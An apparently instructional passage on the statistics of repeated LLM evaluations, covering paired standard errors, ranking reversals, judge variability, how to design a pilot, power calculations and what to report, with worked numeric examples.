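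### The standard error of a difference

Suppose the evaluator tests the two versions of the assistant on separate sets of prompts. The two averages are then independent, so their variances add, as they do for two runs of one evaluation:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

If both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator can do better by subtracting the two scores for each prompt and applying the ordinary formula to those differences. This is a paired comparison. The variance of the differences is

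$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is positive when prompts that are hard for one version are also hard for the other, and the last term then makes the variance smaller. Here are the four scores from the first section, with invented scores for a new version:

| Prompt | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
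| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Standard error | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The unpaired formula gives a standard error of √(0.65² + 0.41²) = 0.76, which is larger than the lead of 0.5. The paired standard error is 0.29, because most of the variation in each column comes from prompts that were easy or hard for both versions.

In terms of prompt, generation and judge-call variance, if ρ is the correlation between the two versions' prompt terms and their variances are equal, then

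$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B) = 2\left[(1-\rho)\frac{\sigma_p^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{NK} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{NKM}\right]$$

The earlier worked example had 50 prompts, 20 generations per prompt and 5 judge calls per generation, with variances of 225, 625 and 36 respectively. If each version gets its own prompts, ρ is 0 and the standard error of the difference is 3.20 points. If they share prompts and ρ is 0.8, it falls to 1.75 points. If someone reruns both versions on the same 50 prompts, the prompt-variance term drops out and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.12 points across reruns.

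Pairing can also remove a run effect if the effect shifts both versions' scores equally. An evaluator who compares today's score for the new version with last month's score for the old one loses that benefit, even if the prompts are the same.

When a judge compares two systems directly, each verdict is a difference on one prompt. Some benchmarks instead compare every system with a fixed baseline. The evaluator can then find the difference between two systems by subtracting their results on each prompt.

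### How much pairing gains on HumanEval

Wang calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or about 4 percentage points. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when two systems are equal. In the table, "averaging" means generating many answers to each question.

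| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

(Without rounding, the first row is 5.5 and 11 points.) Pairing and averaging combine well because pairing reduces the prompt term of the formula above and averaging reduces the generation term.

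The paired figure follows a rule of thumb. Wang found on many benchmarks that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. If the two models have equal variances, this implies a correlation of about one half between their results. Wang's tests involve no judge, so the rule may not hold for judged scores.

Many readers compare two systems by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. Ayyagari warns that this check makes too many systems look tied. On HumanEval, two systems would have to differ by about 15 points for their intervals not to overlap, nearly twice the gap that the paired test requires. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired 95% intervals of around 7 points. Wang calculates that, with intervals of that size, two models must differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant. Many of the differences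 in the report are smaller.

Averaging enough answers per question makes even a difference between 60% and 61% statistically significant, so the evaluator still has to decide whether a difference that small matters.

### The chance that the order reverses

Suppose system A is truly better than B by d points. The difference in a second run varies around d with a standard deviation of $SE_{A-B}$, so the chance that B comes out ahead is

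$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{SE_{A-B}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the new assistant's true lead is 2 points, a second run will reverse the order 27% of the time with separate prompts for each version, 13% of the time with new prompts that both versions share, and 4% of the time with the original prompts. (In the last case, the 2 points have to be the true lead on those particular prompts.)

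An evaluator knows only the observed lead $d$, which has its own error. If all true leads seemed equally plausible beforehand, the difference in the second run varies around $d$ with a variance of $2\,SE_{A-B}^2$, and the chance that the ranking reverses is $\Phi(-d/(\sqrt{2}\,SE_{A-B}))$.

| Lead, in standard errors of the difference | Chance of reversal if this is the true lead | Chance of reversal if this is the observed lead |
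|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The last column may be too optimistic. In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) replaced the assumption that all true effects are equally plausible with a distribution they estimated from over 40,000 medical trials. For a result at exactly 1.96 standard errors, this raised the estimated chance that a repeat would have the opposite sign from 8% to 17%. True effects in those trials were mostly small compared with their standard errors, so chance had usually inflated a result that just reached significance. Nobody seems to have estimated such a distribution for language models, but comparisons between closely matched models probably have the same problem.

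### Significant once, significant again

A significant result is much less likely to repeat than an order is. Suppose the first run's difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, and suppose it also happens to equal the true difference. The second run's difference is then equally likely to fall above or below 1.96 standard errors, so the chance that it is significant again is 50%. In general, if the true difference is z standard errors, the chance of a significant result in the same direction is

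$$\Phi(z - 1.96)$$

Piper, Grittner and colleagues (2019) report a result of this kind in *Exact replication*. They gave ten mice a drug after a stroke and compared them with ten untreated mice. The treated mice had 37% less brain damage, with a p-value of 0.047 (the probability of a difference at least that large if the drug did nothing). They did not repeat the experiment, but calculated that a repeat with another 20 mice would have a 52% chance of giving a significant result, assuming the observed effect was the true one.

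A first p-value of 0.01 raises the chance of repeating the result to 73%. Piper and colleagues calculate that a 95% chance requires a p-value of 0.00032. In the medical trials, where significant effects tend to be overestimates, van Zwet and Goodman estimate only a 29% chance of repeating a result with a p-value of 0.05.

For the support assistant, a lead of 3.43 points is barely significant when the standard error is 1.75. If that is the true lead, half of all second runs will show no significant difference, although 97.5% will still put the new version ahead. The two reports would seem to contradict each other even though only the sample had changed. Even among the medical results with a p-value of 0.05, the direction of the effect was correct in an estimated 93% of cases.

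The same arithmetic applies to the smallest significant differences in Wang's table. A true difference of 8 points on HumanEval would reach significance in only about half of paired runs. Evaluators who want a higher chance of detecting such a difference use a power calculation to choose a larger sample.

### Why rankings are less stable than scores

A system's rank can change because its own score moved or because a neighbour's did. Suppose ten systems are evenly spaced, with each true gap equal to one standard error of the difference. Each neighbouring pair then has an 84% chance of keeping its order. If the nine pairs were independent, the chance that the whole ranking stays the same would be 0.84⁹, or about 21%. The real chance is somewhat lower because neighbouring pairs share a system. A low score makes that system more likely to fall below the one beneath it but less likely to overtake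 the one above, so swaps coincide less often and more runs contain at least one.

Rankings are less stable when models' scores are closer together. For example, Yorke's three unchanged runs ranked one model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Requiring a model to keep its exact rank is a strict test, though. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a ranking of eight models changed when the prompts were resampled, but notes that a model that moves by one position may still be well separated from the rest.

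In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how stable the top ranks are on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 systems shared first place with 79.2%. When Xu and colleagues drew new samples from the tasks and ranked the systems again, the two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples. The third-placed system came first in 26.4%.

Each sample had about 268 tasks instead of 500, which adds noise. That much noise is about right for predicting a second run, because the original ranking also contains sampling error. Using 500 tasks would have meant treating the observed gaps as the true ones.

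The leader's score is also likely to fall in a second run with new tasks, because whoever comes first among many similar systems has usually had some luck that won't repeat. Xu and colleagues estimate that this effect, called the winner's curse, added 0.9 points to the leaders' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points.

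The effect varies between benchmarks. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added only 0.54 points to the top score on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.09 points on WildBench, both of which use LLM judges. Even so, they could not separate the top three models on AlpacaEval 2 or the top two on WildBench. Their analysis covers only variation from the choice of tasks, so regenerating or re-judging the answers would add more.

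An evaluator who treats related scores as independent (pseudoreplication) can make a ranking look far more certain than it is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. They could clearly distinguish the models when they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, but when they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, many positions overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth from the top.

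### Ten re-runs with four judges

Ayyagari's September 2026 study shows how flipped verdicts affect a ranking. Four judges scored ten models' answers, and each judge repeated the evaluation ten times on the same answers at temperature 0. The main benchmarks were an older version of Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), which both compare every model with a fixed baseline.

The flips by the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never changed which models were in its top one, top three or top five, but they did swap some models lower down. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs.

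Ayyagari then tested how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in each ranking could be told apart. For each pair, he resampled the prompts, drew one judge run for each prompt, and checked whether the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in at least 95% of the resamples. With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 pairs failed this test on Arena-Hard and 4 failed on AlpacaEval.

These failures come mainly from the limited number of prompts. When Ayyagari resampled only the prompts, as if the judge were perfectly consistent, the counts were still 6 and 4. Resampling only the judge runs gave 3 and 2. Across all the judges, adding judge variation to prompt variation never made more than one extra pair indistinguishable. A ranking can therefore stay the same in ten re-runs on fixed prompts and still be likely to change with new prompts.

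The number of pairs that fail also depends on which models are in the ranking, since ten models of very different quality would be easier to separate. A pair that only just passes the test has an observed lead of 1.64 standard errors, so by the formula for observed leads, a fresh run would still reverse it about 12% of the time.

The other judges were less consistent about their own top places. These are the results on Arena-Hard:

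| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | Pairs of runs with a different top 3 | Pairs of runs with a different top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 51–62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 0% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0% | 36–56% |

(The ranges come from exact ties.) The flip rates don't explain these changes, which Ayyagari describes mostly as reshuffling by noisier judges. Sonnet 4.5 flipped barely more verdicts than Gemini, and Haiku flipped almost none. Haiku's top five changed because its scores for the fifth- and sixth-place models were almost equal, so a few flips swapped them. Whether a ranking holds depends on the score gaps at the ranks that matter as well as on the noise. All four judges put the same model first in every one of their own runs.

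Ayyagari didn't disable caching, so the true flip rates may be higher, and part of Haiku's consistency could come from stored responses.

He also tested 15 orderings that one might expect, such as a company's flagship model beating its cheaper one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs. Gemini's results contradicted two of the other three in all ten runs, so they were consistent on 14 of the 15. The exception was the order of the two Llama models, which changed between runs. Only eight of the 15 orderings held in every run of every judge that tested them.

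Changing the judge had a larger effect. In three of the seven orderings that failed overall, judges disagreed about which model was better. For example, Gemini always ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges always ranked it below. Gemini may favor its own answers, but a length limit had also cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and judges may differ in how they treat unfinished answers. Eight orderings held under a strict rule that fails an ordering if a single run contradicts it. Ten held when judged by the majority of each judge's runs. Ayyagari chose the 15 orderings himself and none was a published result, so these figures don't estimate how many published comparisons would hold up.

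### Better rankings with almost the same standard error

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, found much less stable rankings when they regenerated the answers. They gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each model answered every problem three times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers marked the answers by hand, so no LLM judge added noise.

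Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on the majority result of all three runs. Yet averaging three runs reduced the standard error by only about 5%, from 0.0288 to 0.0273.

Both findings can be true because the standard error includes differences in difficulty between problems. Reruns don't reduce this part of the error, but it largely cancels when comparing models on the same problems. The models' order can change in a rerun because answers to the same problem vary, and averaging over several runs reduces the effect of that variation.

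In an invented example, two models each solve about 60% of 105 problems, and one has a true lead of 2 points on these problems. Differences between runs account for 30% of the variance, roughly the share Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report.

| | One run | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one model's score | 4.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Spread of the difference when rerun on the same problems | 3.7 points | 2.1 points |
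| Chance that a rerun reverses the order | 29% | 17% |

The standard error falls by only 11%, but the spread that affects the order falls by 42%, the usual effect of dividing by √3. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues say that their standard error also falls roughly in that proportion, but a drop of 5% is too small for that. It would be consistent with a standard error that comes mostly from differences between problems.

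The figure of 10 out of 12 also sounds worse than it is, because one reversed pair is enough to count. Eight models form 28 pairs. If only five of those pairs were close enough to each have a 30% chance of reversing, and they reversed independently, at least one would reverse 83% of the time. Larger differences held up well. Moving from one run to three didn't change which models differed significantly from the reference model.

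The benefit of averaging is harder to judge from this study. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues report that averaging two runs removed about 83% of the reversals and averaging three removed them all. But they measured reversals against a ranking from the same three runs, so the average of all three had to agree with it, and the average of any two was biased toward agreeing. A fair test would compare the averages with a ranking from separate runs.

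## How to design and report a repeated evaluation

An evaluator has to make most of the important choices before collecting any scores. If every generation comes from one day and every score from one judge, no later analysis can show how much the day or the judge affected the results.

### The claim and the list of conditions

Suppose the support assistant's average score is 71 out of 100 across 100 prompts. That score could support several claims, and you need a different kind of repeat to test each one.

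| Claim | What a repeat has to draw again | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant averages about 71 on these prompts | Generations, judge calls, day | Run |
| It averages about 71 on customer questions like these | The same, plus prompts | Prompt |
| Any reasonable judge would give it about 71 | The same, plus judges and instructions | Judge |
| The training method raises scores | Training runs, prompts, generations, judge calls | Training run |

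The last column shows which sample size limits the precision of the claim.

Next, the evaluator lists every condition of the evaluation and marks each as varying or fixed. The claim should state the fixed conditions. Blackwell and colleagues recommend recording the model version, the service used to access it, the settings, the number of repeats and the date.

### A small pilot

The best design depends on the prompt, generation and judge-call variances. A pilot with thirty prompts, K = 3 generations per prompt and M = 2 judge calls per generation would be enough to estimate them, using the subtractions described earlier. Suppose the pilot scores have an average variance of 36 between judge calls on the same generation, an average variance of 643 between generation averages within a prompt, and a variance of 439 between prompt averages. The judge-call variance is then 36, the generation variance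 is 643 − 36/2 = 625, and the prompt variance is 439 − 643/3 ≈ 225, as in the earlier worked example.

With only thirty prompts, the estimate of 225 is rough, with a standard error of about 120. The next calculation shows that this imprecision does little harm to the design.

If the claim extends to other judges or wordings, the pilot has to include some of them. Messing recommends starting with a broad set of plausible judges and comparing them with human labels where these exist. He also tested the benefit of a pilot on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge. After a pilot on 30 questions, he compared designs that used the same number of calls. Asking each question three times under one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on the pilot. Asking each question once worked better, but the error stopped falling once every question had been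 used. The pilot-based design used further calls on other wordings, and with more calls its error was about half that of asking each question once.

### How many prompts and how many generations

Let $c_p$ be the cost of adding a prompt and $c_g$ the cost of a generation with one judge call. With M = 1, the generation variance can include the judge-call variance, so $\sigma_g^2$ here is 625 + 36 = 661. A budget B buys $N = B/(c_p + Kc_g)$ prompts, and the variance of the mean is

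$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{K}\right) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{K}\right)(c_p + Kc_g)$$

When multiplied out, only two terms contain K: $K\sigma_p^2c_g$, which grows with K, and $\sigma_g^2c_p/K$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best K is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_g} \times \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_p^2}}$$

Suppose that writing and checking a prompt costs $1 and a generation with its judge call costs 4 cents. The best K is then √(25 × 2.94) = 8.6, or 9. Here is what a budget of $136 buys:

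| Generations per prompt | Prompts | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 2.61 |
| 4 | 117 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 100 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 75 | 1.85 |
| 50 | 45 | 2.30 |

Any number of generations from 4 to 20 gives a standard error within about 7% of the lowest achievable. If the pilot estimate of the prompt variance had been 105 or 345 instead of 225, the evaluator would have chosen 13 or 7 generations respectively, and the standard error would have risen by less than 2%.

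Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for repeated runs and apply it to their 99 programming problems, where the variance within problems was only 0.28 times the variance between them. At that ratio, a second run is worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about 7 times as much as a generation. They put the threshold at about 3.5, which is where the formula's result passes 1, but the number of runs has to be a whole number. Five runs would be best if a problem cost 88 times as much as a generation.

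The best K is 1 if the evaluator can add prompts freely. When the evaluator can't add prompts, as with most public benchmarks, only extra generations can improve precision, and the gain is limited. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for their median model. For the support assistant, unlimited repetition would halve the interval.

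For a claim about the same 100 prompts, prompt variance doesn't matter, and the required precision determines K, the number of generations per prompt. A standard error of 0.5 requires K = 661/(100 × 0.5²) = 26.4, which rounds up to 27.

By the same reasoning, with these variances, a second call to the same judge for each generation is worthwhile only if a generation costs at least 35 times as much as a judge call. Spending the money on other judges usually helps more. Anand calculates that the best way to use 360 judge calls per system on MT-Bench is to have six judges score 60 items once each. One call per judge per item was best at every budget tested.

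An evaluator can also give some prompts more generations than others. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, their confidence intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* similarly gives more judge calls to the answers whose scores vary most. When some prompts have more repeats than others, the evaluator has to average within each prompt before averaging across prompts, or the prompts with the most variable scores will count for more.

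### Prompts that share a source

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when they aren't. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu had a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answer sets of 100 problems and graded the answers automatically. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

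The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide with either 100 templates or ten, but it contained the right answer 99% of the time with 100 and 51% of the time with ten. Resampling whole templates, a form of clustering, increased the ten-template figure to only 85%, because ten templates provide little information about how much templates vary.

Qiu's remedy is to take that information from a pilot on 15 other questions, which gave an intraclass correlation of 0.74. By the design effect formula, the interval should therefore be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times as wide. Intervals widened this way contained the right answer 93% to 98% of the time.

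For a popular benchmark, existing public results may serve as the pilot. Qiu used the public results of ten randomly chosen systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the spread would increase if the tasks came from only a few software projects. When the tasks came from at least two projects, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 other systems. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as precise a result as 26 tasks chosen at random.

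### How many runs

An evaluator who plans ten generations per prompt should collect two on each of five days, so that the spread across the five runs includes any run effect that varies from day to day.

The standard deviation of a few run averages is itself uncertain. With R runs, its relative error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}$$

With s for the standard deviation of the run averages, the earlier formula for a prediction interval becomes, for a single future run,

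$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}}$$

The confidence interval for the long-run mean is $\bar{x} \pm t\,s/\sqrt{R}$, where t is the 95% multiplier for R − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Runs | Relative error of s | Prediction interval for the next run | Confidence interval for the long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | ± 5.0 s | ± 2.5 s |
| 5 | 35% | ± 3.0 s | ± 1.2 s |
| 10 | 24% | ± 2.4 s | ± 0.7 s |
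| 20 | 16% | ± 2.1 s | ± 0.5 s |

Yorke's three unchanged runs scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, with a mean of 53.4 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The confidence interval for the long-run mean is 53.4 ± 1.5, and the prediction interval for a fourth run is 53.4 ± 3.0. Although the three scores are within 1.2 points of each other, they are compatible with a fourth anywhere from 50.4 to 56.4. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would have given a prediction interval of ± 1.4. These intervals apply only to judging the same answers again.

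Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the prediction interval is narrow enough. This saves money, but the evaluator is likely to stop when the runs happen to agree. With three runs, the observed standard deviation is less than half the true one about 22% of the time. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem.

The evaluator can then check for a run effect by subtracting the variance due to generations and judge calls from the observed variance of the daily averages. With 200 generations a day and no run effect, the support assistant's daily averages should have a standard deviation of √(661/200) = 1.8 points. An observed standard deviation of 1.9 would give no sign of a run effect, while 4.0 would suggest a run effect of about √(16 − 3.3) = 3.6 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of its size.

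### Power

For a comparison, the evaluator needs to know whether the design can detect a difference that matters. The power of a design is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. At the 5% level, that requires the true difference to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If the difference between two systems on the same prompt has a standard deviation of $s_D$ across prompts, detecting a true difference of d takes

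$$N = \left(\frac{2.8\,s_D}{d}\right)^2$$

Suppose an improvement of 2 points would justify releasing the new version of the support assistant. As before, the two versions' prompt terms have a correlation of 0.8, so pairing reduces the relevant prompt variance from 225 to 45. With this smaller variance, and with each prompt now needing generations from both versions at 8 cents a pair, the best K is √(12.5 × 661/45), or about 14. The variance of the differences is then 2 × (45 + 661/14) = 184, and the evaluator needs 362 prompts, at a total cost of about $770. With one generation per prompt from each version, the evaluator would need 2,768 prompts, at a cost of about $3,000.

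An evaluator with only 100 prompts can solve the formula for the smallest difference the design can detect. With 14 generations per prompt and 80% power, that difference is 2.8 × √(184/100) = 3.8 points.

If the claim concerns a fixed set of tasks, the runs are the sample, and each system needs $2(2.8\,s/d)^2$ of them, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the run averages and $d$ is the difference to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues apply this to their coding agents, whose run averages had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. For a 5-point improvement their table lists two runs per agent, but this assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation. A t-test that estimates it from those four runs would detect the improvement only about 45% of the time.

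### Checks while the scores come in

Before the main run, the evaluator should check for caching by sending the same judge request several times and comparing the response identifiers. If there is a cache, they should turn it off or use another route.

Missing scores are easy to overlook. In Anand's study, some judges that reason before answering returned empty responses because the token limit was only large enough for a score. A write-up can therefore list a judge that contributed no scores. Every evaluation should report how many calls returned a usable verdict, as Yorke does (16,996 of 17,000). The evaluator should also decide in advance how to handle prompts that lack a score, because the hardest prompts may be the most likely to lack one.

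### Analysis and small samples

For a claim about new prompts, the evaluator applies the ordinary standard error formula to the prompt averages. For a claim about the same prompts, the standard error comes from the variance within prompts. If $s_i^2$ is the variance of the K generation scores for prompt $i$, it is

$$SE_{\text{same prompts}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i^2}{K}}$$

The support assistant's two standard errors are 1.7 and 0.8 points with 100 prompts and ten generations per prompt. Neither includes a run effect. If the evaluator finds one across the runs, they add $\sigma_r^2/R$ to the squared standard error.

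Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is too narrow for small samples. In their simulations of right-or-wrong tests with 100 questions, the interval contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question on a 20-question test correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval includes only 100%, even though the model's true accuracy could be lower.

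The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, avoids this. For a proportion $\hat{p}$ out of n, with z = 1.96, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same range. For clustered or paired questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only their Bayesian intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in small samples. Their simulations somewhat favour these intervals, because they drew the true accuracies from the distributions that the Bayesian calculation assumes. When that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual interval based on the standard error.

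The Wilson interval applies only to independent right-or-wrong results. For judge scores on a scale with more than two values, the evaluator can replace 1.96 with the t multiplier, which is 2.09 for 20 prompts. A fall from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with the fall to 51% in Qiu's experiment, so grouping related prompts correctly matters much more than the choice of interval.

### What to report

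The table gives the minimum for two evaluations. One is Yorke's, and the other is an invented run of the support assistant.

| | Yorke's default set-up, October 2026 | Support assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Score of GPT-4.1 mini against o3-mini: 53.4 out of 100 | Mean helpfulness: 71.0 out of 100 |
| What was resampled | Judge calls | Prompts, generations, judge calls, days |
| Independent units | 3 runs | 100 prompts, 5 daily runs |
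| Standard error | 0.35, for judging the same answers again | 1.7, for new prompts |
| Run-to-run standard deviation | 0.60 | 1.9, on the same prompts |
| Flip rate | 21.2% of prompts | 6% of 200 answers judged twice, with a pass mark of 60 |
| Judge and version | GPT-4.1, version 2025-04-14 | GPT-4.1, version 2025-04-14 |
| Temperature | Judge 0 | Assistant 1, judge 1 |

Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative judge set-ups in advance and reporting how much each one changes the average and the individual outcomes. Each alternative needs its own repeat run with nothing changed, because the flip rate differs so much between set-ups.

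Someone could summarise Yorke's three runs misleadingly like this:

> GPT-4.1 mini beats o3-mini, with a highly reproducible score of 53.4 (standard error 0.35).

A correct version is longer:

> GPT-4.1 (version 2025-04-14, temperature 0) compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. It judged the same answers three times on one day and gave GPT-4.1 mini an average score of 53.4, where 50 means the two models are even. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6, and the 95% prediction interval for another such run is 50.4 to 56.4. The outcome changed between runs on about 21% of prompts. These figures do not account for variation from new prompts or new answers. When asked for a verdict without reasoning, the same judge gave GPT-4.1 mini 49.4.

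### Current practice and standards

Most papers leave out much of this. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 that use LLM judges, found 628, and sampled 320 of them. Of these, 227 turned out to compare systems with a judge. A language model extracted what each paper disclosed:

| Disclosure | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
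| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact judge version | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of answer order | 15.9% |

A person checked 30 papers without seeing the model's answers. Their results were close to the model's on repetition (16.7% against 20.0%) but not on versions (73% against 53%), so the figure for versions is much less certain. Anand also warns that the 19.8% may be too high because it includes some papers that repeated judge calls only to swap the order of the answers.

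The missing information matters because the improvements are often small. Anand found 17 papers that reported a gain on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points when converted to a 0-to-5 scale. Anand estimates that with the benchmark's 80 items, a difference must be at least 0.54 points to be significant, and all 17 gains were smaller. However, that threshold allows for a change of judge, and it was calculated from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. For a claim about a single fixed judge, Anand's variances imply a threshold of about 0.26 points. The median gain would still be too small to be significant, but some of the 17 might be large enough.

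Since 2024, the checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has said that authors should clearly state the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", such as the initialization or the overall run. This is the same information as the "what was resampled" row above. Recht (2025) quotes the checklist's wording in *standard error of what now*, while complaining of "statistics creep". Authors may answer "no" to the question about error bars if they justify it, and the *paper information checklist* gives computational expense as an example of a good reason.

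In NIST's AI 800-3 (February 2026), Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating performance on a fixed benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. Using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, they confirm that the ordinary standard error is valid only for the wider population. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Their statistical model narrows the intervals but requires more assumptions. NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for running and reporting automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds with findings about the reliability of AI agents.

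Inspect, a free evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does most of the arithmetic. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, it has built-in functions for ordinary, bootstrapped and clustered standard errors. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect averages repeated generations for each prompt before calculating statistics across prompts. Ten generations from one prompt therefore don't count as ten prompts by default. The evaluator still has to specify which prompts share a source.

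The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) computes clustered intervals, paired tests and power from a table with one row per item and model. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, since nine models make 36 pairs and a few are likely to look different by chance. Chandrahas applied it to published MMLU scores for nine models from 2024 or earlier, and three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant. If the individual answers had been available, a paired test would probably have separated more of the models.

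### Cost and when one run is enough

Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are expensive, particularly for academic groups. Their experiment used more than 25 billion tokens. Nine runs per system may not be feasible for long agent tasks, and an evaluator may reasonably prefer one run on more tasks.

The objection is weaker for most judged evaluations of single answers. Spreading the same generations over five days adds no generations or judge calls, and a pilot of 90 generations with two judge calls each costs a few dollars at the prices above. In Ayyagari's initial pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. The overall winner was the same every time, although 6.4% of verdicts flipped and ten of the 50 pairs got more than one verdict. At a cent per call, those 500 calls would cost $5, the same as one human judgment.

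A single run is enough in some cases. If prompts are easy to obtain and the claim is about new prompts, the best design is one generation for each of many prompts, and the standard error across prompts already includes the variation from generations and judge calls. One run also suffices when the difference between two systems is much larger than any plausible variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one run per agent can detect a 10-point difference. If someone has recently repeated the same set-up, a new evaluation can use the standard deviation from those runs.

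One run isn't enough if the systems are close, if someone will act on individual verdicts, or if the evaluator has no idea how large the run effect is. Rerunning a small part of the evaluation on another day helps only a little in estimating that effect. With 50 prompts and one generation each, the difference between the support assistant's averages on two days would have a standard deviation of about 5 points from variation in generations and judge calls alone. The rerun would therefore reveal only a shift of 10 points or more.
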